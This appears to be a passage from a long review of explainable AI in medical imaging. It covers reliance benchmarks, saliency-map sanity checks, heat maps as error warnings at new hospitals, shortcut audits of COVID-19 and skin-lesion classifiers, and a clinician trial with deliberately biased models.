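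The usual definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions about whether a clinician relies on a model too much or too little. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 films, and a radiologist follows it on 72 of those 80 and on 14 of the other 20. She gets 78 films right, two fewer than if she had always followed the model, which suggests that she relied on it too little. But 14 of her 22 errors came from following wrong advice, which suggests that she relied on it too much.

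They instead ask how well an ideal user of the same information could have done. The ideal user sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's, knows how likely each answer is to be right given this information, and picks the one more likely to be right. This user's average score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always choosing the AI or always choosing the human, whichever is better. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that choosing between the human's and the AI's answers in each case could improve the score. Explanations don't change the benchmark because they give an ideal user no new information, so the same benchmark applies to every arm of an experiment.

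Guo, Wu and colleagues also calculate the score of an ideal user who must accept the AI's answer as often as the real participants did but can choose the best cases for doing so. This score lies between the benchmark and actual performance. Suppose the baseline is 80%, the benchmark 88% and the team's actual accuracy 82%, so the team has gained two of the eight available points. If the constrained ideal user would score 87%, the team lost one point by following the AI too often or too rarely (the "reliance loss") and five by following it on the wrong cases (the "discrimination loss"). This split serves the same purpose as the one between threshold and d′, but is in units of accuracy.

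They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved participants' answers when the AI was right, worsened them when it was wrong, and made no significant difference overall. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. These participants needed help recognising which answers to doubt, and warning them to be more sceptical in general would have achieved almost nothing.

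The size of that loss is less certain than its cause. Each law school question is different, so the data cannot show how often the AI is right on questions of that kind, and fitting an ideal user to the data will overestimate how well that user could perform. Guo, Wu and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar questions grouped together.

The benchmark can also show that an experiment left little room for complementarity. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from their opinions. Team accuracy was lower than the AI's in almost every condition, and no explanation could have raised it far above the AI's. In the law school experiment, the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, and combining their judgments could have improved accuracy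 considerably. Researchers can make this check before showing anyone an explanation, using only the model's outputs and a pilot group of clinicians who read the same cases unaided.

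## Do heat maps carry a warning that a prediction is wrong at a new hospital?

Heat maps can warn of errors only if they look different for wrong predictions than for correct ones, but developers often run a weaker check. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) presents a chest X-ray classifier and applies seven explanation methods to X-rays of patients who really had the finding in question. The maps highlighted the heart when it was enlarged, and the edge of the lung when air had leaked around it. *PulmoSight-XAI* concludes that the predictions rest on relevant anatomy rather than on confounders in the dataset. But the check included no false alarms, and the maps for those might highlight the same places.

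Until recently, researchers mostly tested whether a heat map depends on the network at all and whether it highlights the diseased area. Those tests, too, did not address whether a map can warn that a prediction is wrong at a new hospital.

### Does the map depend on the network?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map explaining a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

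Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backprop, which traces the output back through the network and drops negative influences, produced almost the same map when the weights were random. With some other methods, the outline of a bird in a photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. An edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network or training data, produced similar images. A map can therefore look sensible just because it traces outlines in the image, such as those of the ribs, heart and diaphragm on a chest X-ray.

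Whether a method passes also depends on the test. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, randomised a network trained on chest X-rays. A method passed if its maps from the original and randomised networks were less alike than the maps of two randomly paired X-rays. Guided Backprop passed. It also passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label.

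Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the network's weights. A map can pass even when the network has learned to use a hospital's marker, and it can look the same whether the output is right or wrong.

### Does the map fall on the disease?

Arun and colleagues compared heat maps from eight methods with outlines of pneumothorax (air around the lung) and boxes around pneumonia. They treated each pixel of a map as a guess about whether disease was present there, and scored the guesses by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For comparison, they averaged all the outlines in the training and validation sets into a single picture and used it for every patient.

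For pneumothorax, this fixed picture scored 0.142. The eight methods ranged from 0.024 to 0.224, and only the best of them, XRAI, was significantly better than the fixed picture. A network trained to outline pneumothorax reached 0.404. For pneumonia, the average box scored 0.465 and beat every method except XRAI, though XRAI failed the randomisation test. Disease tends to occur in the same parts of the chest, so a map can cover a likely place without giving the radiologist any information about the particular patient.

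Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, added a comparison with radiologists. They tested seven methods, and their results suggest that heat maps perform worse than human clinicians (Harvard Medical School, *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*). One of their measures, the hit rate, is how often a map's hottest point lies inside the area that radiologists outlined. Other radiologists did the same task, so the human score reflects how much experts disagree with each other (*Beyond Diagnosis*, 2025). The gap between maps and radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

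When a heat map misses the annotated region, the network may have used something other than the disease, or the map may misrepresent what the network used. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by keeping only cases in which editing the annotated regions changes the model's output and editing the background does not. In those cases the model probably used the annotated regions, so a map that highlights other regions is probably inaccurate.

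The hit rate cannot be used to test whether heat maps warn of false alarms, however good the benchmark. If a network reports pneumonia in a man with clear lungs, there is no pneumonia for the map to locate. Localisation studies leave out such outputs, although radiologists most need a warning about them.

### A test at three hospital sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this directly in the preprint *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). These were DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. They then tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions,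 counting each finding on each X-ray separately.

At the new hospitals, both networks still ranked patients fairly well, but the thresholds set at NIH often failed. The convolutional network detected 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but under 1% at Stanford, although its AUC for oedema at Stanford was still 0.83. When a network called a finding present, which Chapagai and colleagues term a flag, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the network and the site.

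The heat maps located disease less reliably than radiologists did. On 520 findings from the Stanford benchmark, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. The rate for radiologists was 88.8%. The convolutional network's rate ranged from 96% for enlarged hearts at NIH to 5% for thickening of the lung lining (pleura) in Hanoi.

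To compare right flags with wrong ones, Chapagai and colleagues needed a measure that works when there is no disease to hit. They chose anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

If 60% of the attribution lies in a region covering 40% of the image, the enrichment is E = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A map spread evenly over the whole image has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image is necessary because hospitals frame the chest differently, and a tightly cropped X-ray would otherwise score higher just because the region fills more of it. A computer drew the region around the lungs and heart and widened it slightly to include the pockets at the base of the lungs where fluid collects. On average, at least 96% of the area of radiologists' annotations lay inside it.

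For the man with clear lungs, enrichment would be low if the red patch were on the metal marker by his shoulder and high if it were over the base of his right lung.

Their measure of warning is the failure-detection AUROC (also abbreviated AUC), which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen right decision above a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, the score does no better than chance, and below 0.5, wrong decisions tend to score higher than right ones.

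Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues hypothesized that maps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that wrong flags would have less concentrated maps than right ones, and that enrichment would detect errors at new hospitals better than the network's own confidence.

The convolutional network's maps became less concentrated for five of the six findings tested at Stanford and four of the ten tested in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. For an enlarged heart at Stanford, the median enrichment fell from 1.94 to 1.71. The transformer's maps became more concentrated in some cases and less in others. A hospital might use such shifts to monitor its patients as a population, but a radiologist can't use them to decide which flags to doubt.

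### Right flags and wrong flags

To test whether enrichment adds information beyond confidence, Chapagai and colleagues built a detector from two measures of confidence. The first, the margin, is the distance between the network's output and the threshold for raising a flag. The second is how closely the network's outputs agree for an X-ray and its mirror image. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment as an added input, and applied it unchanged to the other half and to the new hospitals. A hospital that buys a monitoring tool calibrated elsewhere would use it in the same way as the new hospitals in this test.

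| Network and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change when enrichment joins the confidence detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

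*Failure-detection AUROC for flagged findings, from Chapagai and colleagues.*

Enrichment was close to chance at NIH and Stanford. Adding it to confidence raised the AUROC by at most 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site, so any benefit the study missed would be small.

Confidence was only a moderate guide to which flags were false. When Chapagai and colleagues kept the half of the flags with the largest margins, the share of false flags fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network and the site. They did not test whether clinicians would use a displayed confidence score well.

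Enrichment clearly helped tell true flags from false ones in one case, the convolutional network in Hanoi, where enrichment had an AUROC of 0.618. LIME and SHAP maps showed an effect in the same direction, so the result cannot be due to Grad-CAM alone. Enrichment was still a poorer guide than the network's confidence. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping only the half with the largest confidence margins reduced it to 42.1%.

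The table shows that adding enrichment made the confidence detector worse in Hanoi, although enrichment was informative there. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often. The detector had therefore learned to treat a concentrated map as a sign of error, when in Hanoi it was a sign that the flag was correct.

### Why the relation reversed

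This can happen even if the maps for a given finding mean the same thing at each hospital. In an invented example, a network raises 100 flags for an enlarged heart, all with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 for infiltration (a vague shadow in the lung), all with 1.3. At one hospital, 80 of the heart flags and 20 of the infiltration flags are right. Enrichment then has a failure-detection AUROC of 0.8 across all 200 flags, although it cannot separate right flags from wrong ones within either finding. At another hospital, where 20 heart flags and 80 infiltration flags are right, the same enrichment values give an AUROC of 0.2.

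Much of the reversal seems to have arisen this way. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the median AUROC of the convolutional network's enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. A radiologist can already see which finding the network has flagged, so if she knows that its infiltration flags are usually wrong, she can doubt them without a heat map.

Differences in the labels may also have contributed. A program extracted the NIH labels from written reports, and *CheXpert* (2019), which introduced the Stanford dataset, calls it problematic to test models on labels made this way. Some NIH flags counted as wrong are probably real findings that the labels missed, and their maps would look like those of correct flags. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label. But noisy labels cannot fully explain the results, because the Stanford labels also came from a consensus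 of radiologists and enrichment was still at chance there. The convolutional network produced only 480 flags on the Stanford data, so the estimates there are less precise.

To check whether the rule learned at NIH was simply wrong for the new hospitals, Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector at each site with that site's own labels, an analysis they added after the planned ones. Refitting did not clearly improve the detection of wrong flags at any site. In Hanoi, the detector now gave the convolutional network's enrichment a positive weight, but the gain was only 0.009 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024).

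Enrichment did help detect missed findings. When the convolutional network raised no flag, its maps were more concentrated on the chest if it had missed something than if there was nothing to find. The AUROC was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi, all far enough below 0.5 to be informative in reverse. These misses were often near misses, with strong evidence for the finding that fell just short of the threshold. The margin already captures most of this, and the detector fitted at NIH gained less than 0.01 from enrichment. After refitting with local labels, enrichment added 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi.

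To use this information, a hospital would need its own labelled cases and maps for findings that the network classifies as absent. Chapagai and colleagues think the hospital would do better to use those cases to reset the thresholds and recalibrate the confidence scores.

### Why the map averages to the score

In some networks there is a mathematical reason not to treat the map as separate evidence. The convolutional network turns each X-ray into 1,024 coarse maps on a 10-by-10 grid. Let A_k(u, v) be the value of map *k* in grid cell (u, v), and let *N* be the number of cells, here 100. The network first averages each map over the grid:

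F_k = (1/N) Σ_{u,v} A_k(u, v).

It then calculates the score *z* for a finding, such as pneumonia, by multiplying each average by a learned weight w_k, adding the results and adding a constant *b*, the bias:

z = Σ_k w_k F_k + b.

The class activation map uses the same weights but applies them in each cell, before any averaging:

M(u, v) = Σ_k w_k A_k(u, v).

Now average *M* over the grid. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so

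(1/N) Σ_{u,v} M(u, v) = Σ_k w_k [ (1/N) Σ_{u,v} A_k(u, v) ] = Σ_k w_k F_k = z − b.

The average of the map is the score, apart from the bias. Grad-CAM produces essentially the same map in such a network, because the sensitivities it uses as weights are w_k/N in every cell, as the equations above show. The Grad-CAM map is therefore *M* divided by *N*, with negative values set to zero. (The equality with the score holds for the full map, before this last step.)

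In a network of this kind, the heat map shows the same evidence that produced the probability, laid out over the image. A strong red patch beside "pneumonia, 96%" therefore does not independently confirm the number, though a radiologist may feel that it does. *CheXpedition* (2020) also scaled each map by the output probability, so that more confident predictions looked brighter. A reader who took the brightness as further support for the prediction would be counting the confidence twice.

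The equation fixes only the average of the map, though. On a grid of four cells, a map with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 and a map with 1 in every cell both average 1, so they give the same score. Yet the evidence comes from one cell in the first map and from all four in the second. The pattern could still distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, but the derivation cannot show whether it does.

For flagged findings, the correlation between enrichment and the margin was no stronger than 0.15 in either direction, so enrichment measured something other than confidence. But what it measured was only weakly related to whether the flag was right. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false alarm requires strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a real case.

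The transformer doesn't average its last maps in this way, so the equation doesn't apply to it. Its enrichment was no more useful for flagging wrong predictions. Grad-CAM suited the transformer poorly, but LIME and SHAP maps were also near chance, with AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

Chapagai and colleagues repeated the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, and the Grad-CAM maps of both networks passed. This means the maps depended on what the networks had learned, so they did not fail to flag the networks' errors simply because they ignored the networks.

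### What a finer measure might find

Enrichment is a crude summary of a heat map. It measures how much of the colour lies in the chest but not where in the chest, so a patch at the top of the lung counts as much as one at the base. A radiologist would notice if a map for fluid around the lung, which collects at the base when a patient stands, highlighted only the top. Enrichment is best suited to catching maps that highlight areas outside the chest, but these were rare with the convolutional network, where fewer than 3% of flags had an enrichment below 1. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a network that relies on a metal marker for many of its outputs.

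Other summaries of heat maps might give a better warning. Chapagai and colleagues mention that disagreement between explanation methods was often large, but they did not test whether it signals a wrong prediction. They also cite Zain and colleagues, who used the Hanoi dataset to compare heat maps with boxes drawn by radiologists and concluded that overlap with a box should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis. This gives some reason to doubt that closer attention to location would be enough.

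No radiologist looked at the maps in this experiment. A radiologist could interpret a highlighted patch using its position, the shadow beneath it, the patient's history and knowledge of the disease, and might find a warning that a single number would not capture. But she might also be reassured, because most of the convolutional network's maps looked anatomically plausible, including those for its false alarms.

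## Can explanations show experts that a model has learned the wrong cue?

A radiologist who sees an odd heat map has to decide what to do about one patient, while an auditor decides whether anyone should use the model at all, before or after a hospital installs it.

Such an audit usually starts with explanations for a large sample of images. The auditors look for recurring cues that have no medical meaning, such as a metal marker, and hypothesize that the model relies on one of them. They then test the hypothesis by altering only that cue in the image, or by trying the model at a hospital where the cue is no longer associated with the disease.

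An auditor needs a large sample of maps because a shortcut may show up in only a few. Suppose a model's maps highlight a marker on 2% of films. An auditor who looks at 10 maps has an 18% chance of seeing at least one such film, and one who looks at 200 has a 98% chance. Joseph Janizek, who helped audit COVID-19 models, says in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that its problems become clear only over many.

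### The COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), a preprint that led to a 2021 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that these teams had often taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative X-rays from another. A network could then get nearly every answer right by recognising the source.

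To test this, they built a similar dataset from 112,120 negative NIH films and 408 films that other researchers had gathered from publications and websites. They also trained their own networks. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that research teams tended to publish directions for building a model instead of the model itself. The audit therefore examined close copies of the published models.

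The networks reached an average AUC of 0.992 on new films from the same sources, but 0.76 on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing gives 0.5, so they lost about half of their advantage over chance. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish films, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative films came from the same region. The AUC of these networks still fell, from 0.995 on new Spanish films to 0.70 on the original dataset.

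A fall like this can have other causes. Films in journal articles probably show more obvious disease than films of patients who merely had a positive laboratory test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish films, counting as positive only those on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, both after this change and when they used simpler networks.

The team first used heat maps to look for cues the classifiers might be using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left and right markers on the film, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. To find more possible cues, the team trained a generative network to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also added or removed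 markers and altered the borders of the image. Because a generative network learns whatever separates the two sets of films, whether or not the classifier uses it, the team then gave the altered films to the classifiers. The classifiers reliably put them in the class they had been altered to resemble, so the alterations must have included most of what the classifiers relied on, though this test could not separate the effect of one cue from another.

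Editing the films by hand showed that the network relied partly on the markers. When the team swapped the markers between a positive film and a negative one, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative film rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive film it fell only from above 99.9% to about 99%, so other features of that film, valid or not, were enough to support a positive prediction. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each film, and at most four of them changed the output more than the marker did.

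The team also noticed that the maps highlighted the shoulders on positive films, where the shoulders tended to be higher in the frame than on negative films. When the team moved the shoulders in a negative film to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose several hundredfold, although the predicted probability stayed below 1%.

The edits are the best evidence that the networks used these cues. They don't show how much each cue contributed to the networks' overall accuracy, because they measure the effect on individual films. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of the performance disappeared at the new site and shortcuts could explain some of the rest. They did not measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts.

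Their evidence for shortcuts that survive external validation is indirect but worrying. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction the X-ray beam passed through the chest, and the networks could still do both at new sites, with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that only recognises men will do better than chance at both, and a hospital that checks only accuracy would not notice the shortcut. This is a good reason to examine which cues a model uses as well as how often it is right.

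It is less clear how much the explanations helped to discover the shortcuts. The team suspected the networks from the start because of how others had assembled the data, and earlier work on pneumonia had already drawn attention to markers. The hypothesis that the networks used shoulder position is better evidence that explanations can aid discovery, because the maps helped to suggest it.

### Cues that have no location

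A heat map works well for showing that a model relies on a marker, because the marker occupies one spot on the film, but poorly for showing reliance on a photograph's colour balance, which is a property of the whole image.

In a later audit, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2023, DeGrave and colleagues examined such cues in five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They used a generative model to alter images of skin until a classifier changed its output, and dermatologists described the medically meaningful differences between the versions. The classifiers relied partly on the pattern of pigment in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and on colour balance. A heat map might have highlighted the surrounding skin, but it couldn't have shown the dermatologists that the classifiers were responding to its texture.

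The audit needed dermatologists to judge whether each difference was medically relevant, which the generative model cannot do. A counterfactual image may also change several features at once. As with the COVID-19 films, a difference that an expert spots is therefore only a hypothesis about what affected the model's output until someone alters that feature alone.

### When nobody knows what to look for

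Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can expose a shortcut that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they planted cues in the images on which they trained their models. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays and identified breeds from photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

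They then checked that each model really used its cue. If *j* is the class that goes with the cue, their score is

score = P( output is *j* after adding the cue | output was not *j* before ).

A model counted as defective if the cue moved more than 85% of such images into class *j*, and as normal if that figure was below 10% for every cue and class.

The team tested four kinds of feature attribution, TCAV, and influence functions. In TCAV, the user collects examples of a concept, such as films with a tag, and the method measures how much the output depends on that concept. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each contributed to an output.

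The team compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They measured visual similarity on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated photographs score close to 0.

| Method | Hand films, model uses tag | Hand films, model ignores tag | Knee films, model uses tag | Knee films, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
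| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

*Similarity between maps of tagged films and an ideal map of the tag, from Adebayo and colleagues.*

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the model ignored it. With SmoothGrad on the knee films, there was almost no difference. An auditor who suspects that the model uses the tag therefore learns little from seeing it highlighted, and needs to remove the tag and check whether the output changes.

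An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may never look at films that contain it. A map of an untagged film cannot highlight a tag, so it can help only if the defective model's maps look strange in some other way. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that defective and normal models produced for the same untagged hand films. Guided Backprop maps had a similarity of 0.75, so the defect barely showed. For the other three methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the team's rule of thumb, so these maps did differ. The team nevertheless concluded that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. That seems right in practice, because a hospital has no normal version of its model to compare with, and a difference between two maps of an untagged film doesn't point to the tag.

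The blurred background was hard to detect, even when users tested for it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, but only if the user had thought of the cue and supplied examples of it. When the team tested only ordinary clinical concepts, TCAV gave similar results for defective and normal models. Influence functions also required the user to start with an image that contained the cue.

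Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants knew about the possible cues and others did not. Among those who did not know, the defective model received a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with each kind of explanation, so no explanation led this group to clearly reject it. Among those who knew, the median was also 4 without explanations, but 2 with TCAV and 3 with the other explanations.

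These results are slightly more favorable to explanations than the paper's conclusion that none was effective for uninformed participants. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, that group gave the normal model a 4 and the defective model a 3, whereas without explanations they gave both a 4. The explanations seem to have made participants somewhat uneasy about the defective model, but not enough to reject it. The task was about dogs, so it did not involve medical knowledge.

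Despite the pessimism about unknown cues, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting them, and proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation on this task. Even if a method did well on such a comparison, the auditor might still have to work out what the cue is.

An audit should therefore begin with a list of suspected cues. The auditor can compile it from records of where the images came from, which scanners produced them and how staff positioned the patients. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected cue and explaining the output that the cue would favour. For the pneumonia network, the auditor would explain the output "pneumonia" for films with the metal marker. Those films should come from the hospitals that supplied the training data, since a new hospital's films may not have the marker.

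### Monitoring explanations after installation

A hospital using a model may want to know whether its patients have changed in a way that affects the model. Checking accuracy requires true diagnoses, which often arrive late or never. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes monitoring the model's explanations instead, for models that use tables of data such as laboratory values.

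Their detector takes SHAP scores for a set of patients like those in the training data and for a set of new patients. A second model then predicts, from the scores alone, which set each patient belongs to. If the second model's AUC is about 0.5, the original model uses its inputs in the same way for both sets. A higher AUC indicates an explanation shift, and the second model's weights show which inputs are responsible.

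Monitoring SHAP scores has advantages over monitoring the inputs directly. A change in a variable that the model ignores doesn't raise an alarm, because that variable's SHAP score stays at zero. The scores can also reveal changes in how variables combine. In one simulation with 50,000 samples from each population, two variables kept the same individual distributions but became slightly correlated. Separate tests on each variable found no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on the SHAP scores detected the change with near certainty.

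But an explanation shift doesn't mean that the model has become less accurate. Mougan and colleagues give an example that illustrates this, although they use it for another purpose. A model predicts an outcome by adding two numbers. In the training data, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges swap. The SHAP scores change completely, but the overall distribution of predictions does not. If the outcome still equals the sum, the model is as accurate as before.

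Accuracy can also fall without any explanation shift. If a new treatment halved the number of deaths from sepsis but patients arrived with the same laboratory values as before, the SHAP scores would stay the same, because they depend only on the model and its inputs. The detector would raise no alarm, even though the model predicted twice as many deaths as occurred. Mougan and colleagues accept that their method doesn't overcome the known limits on predicting a model's decline without true outcomes. An alarm from the detector is a reason to collect some diagnoses and measure accuracy. The heat maps that Chapagai and colleagues studied need to be interpreted with the same caution, since a concentrated map was a sign of error at one hospital and of a correct flag at another.

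### Tests that need no explanation

An auditor can also change the input and watch the output, without asking for an explanation. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They audited eight systems on 2,548 written yes-or-no questions about X-rays, such as whether a film shows a given finding. Two of the systems were language models that received only the question.

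One of the text-only models, MedGemma-27B-text, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, a higher score than two of the systems that received the X-ray. On a subset in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes. High accuracy on such questions is therefore not evidence that a system used the X-ray.

The obvious test is to withhold the image, but the result depends on what a system does when it has nothing to look at. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64% of its previously correct answers, while Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore relied mainly on swaps. They kept the question and replaced the film with another patient's, which either agreed with the original about the finding or did not. A system that uses the film properly should keep its answer in the first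 case and change it in the second. Their measure is

(% of correct answers that change when the finding differs) − (% that change when the finding is the same).

A system that ignores the image scores 0. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 0 because it answered yes to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new film differed on the finding and 13.6% when the finding was the same, so its answers varied with the image but hardly at all with the disease. Gemma-4-26B did better, changing 54% and 22%, but it still kept almost half of its correct answers when the new film made them wrong.

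Someone could have drawn a plausible heat map for any of these answers. The swap exposes the problem more directly, and the auditor needs no theory of what the system is doing. But a system can score well without using the right part of the image. If patients with a collapsed lung usually have a chest drain, a system that detects only the drain will often change its answer correctly when the film changes. To catch this, the auditor has to suspect the drain and alter it while leaving the lung unchanged.

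Auditors can look for some shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that each respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate COVID-19 films from the others, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. The paper reports both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A heat map would show these cues poorly. But each detective covers only the property it was built for, so a negative result doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

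If a model's accuracy has already fallen, an auditor can ask which changes in the patients or records caused the fall. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the fall among the possible causes the way SHAP divides an output among inputs. In an invented example, a sepsis model's accuracy drops from 85% to 75% at a new hospital, where patients are older and the same laboratory values go with sepsis less often. Reweighting the old hospital's records gives an estimated accuracy of 82% if only age had changed, and 79% if only the link between laboratory values and sepsis had changed. The change in age therefore lowers accuracy by 3 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second (79% to 75%), an average of 3.5. The change in the link lowers it by 6 or 7 points, an average of 6.5, and the two averages add up to the 10 points lost.

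With that result, the hospital knows that retraining on older patients would not be enough. However, Zhang and colleagues assume that the auditor has data from both hospitals, has measured every relevant variable and knows which variables cause which. The old records must also include patients like the new ones, because reweighting cannot add 80-year-olds to records that stop at age 60.

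## Do clinicians who see explanations reject wrong advice?

### A model that mistook age for pneumonia

Jabbour and colleagues published the most direct test of this question in JAMA in 2023. They trained models to be biased, showed clinicians the models' outputs with or without heat maps, and measured whether seeing the heat maps made clinicians less susceptible to the bias.

The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for hospital patients in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, they read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they made separate judgements about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

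Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's outputs with heat maps and 231 to see the outputs alone. The clinicians judged the first two vignettes unaided to set a baseline. The next six came with outputs, some from standard models and some from biased ones, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The team trained a network to predict a patient's age from the X-ray and told clinicians that its output was the likelihood of pneumonia. Patients aged 80 or older therefore got a high pneumonia score whether or not they had the disease. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

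Heat maps should have made this error easy to spot. The shortcut was in a specific part of the X-ray, the maps accurately showed what the network used, and bone density is clearly not a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the problem and stop relying on the predictions.

The results below also draw on AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on a radiology news site.

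| | Output alone | Output with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased models | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

*Diagnostic accuracy, with the change in percentage points from the unaided baseline of 73%, from The Hospitalist and AuntMinnie.*

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heat maps recovered only 2.2 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without heat maps, most of the drop came from lower specificity, as clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients did not have. This error would be expected if clinicians followed a model that labels every 80-year-old's X-ray as pneumonia. Heat maps did little to restore specificity.

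### What the null result can bear

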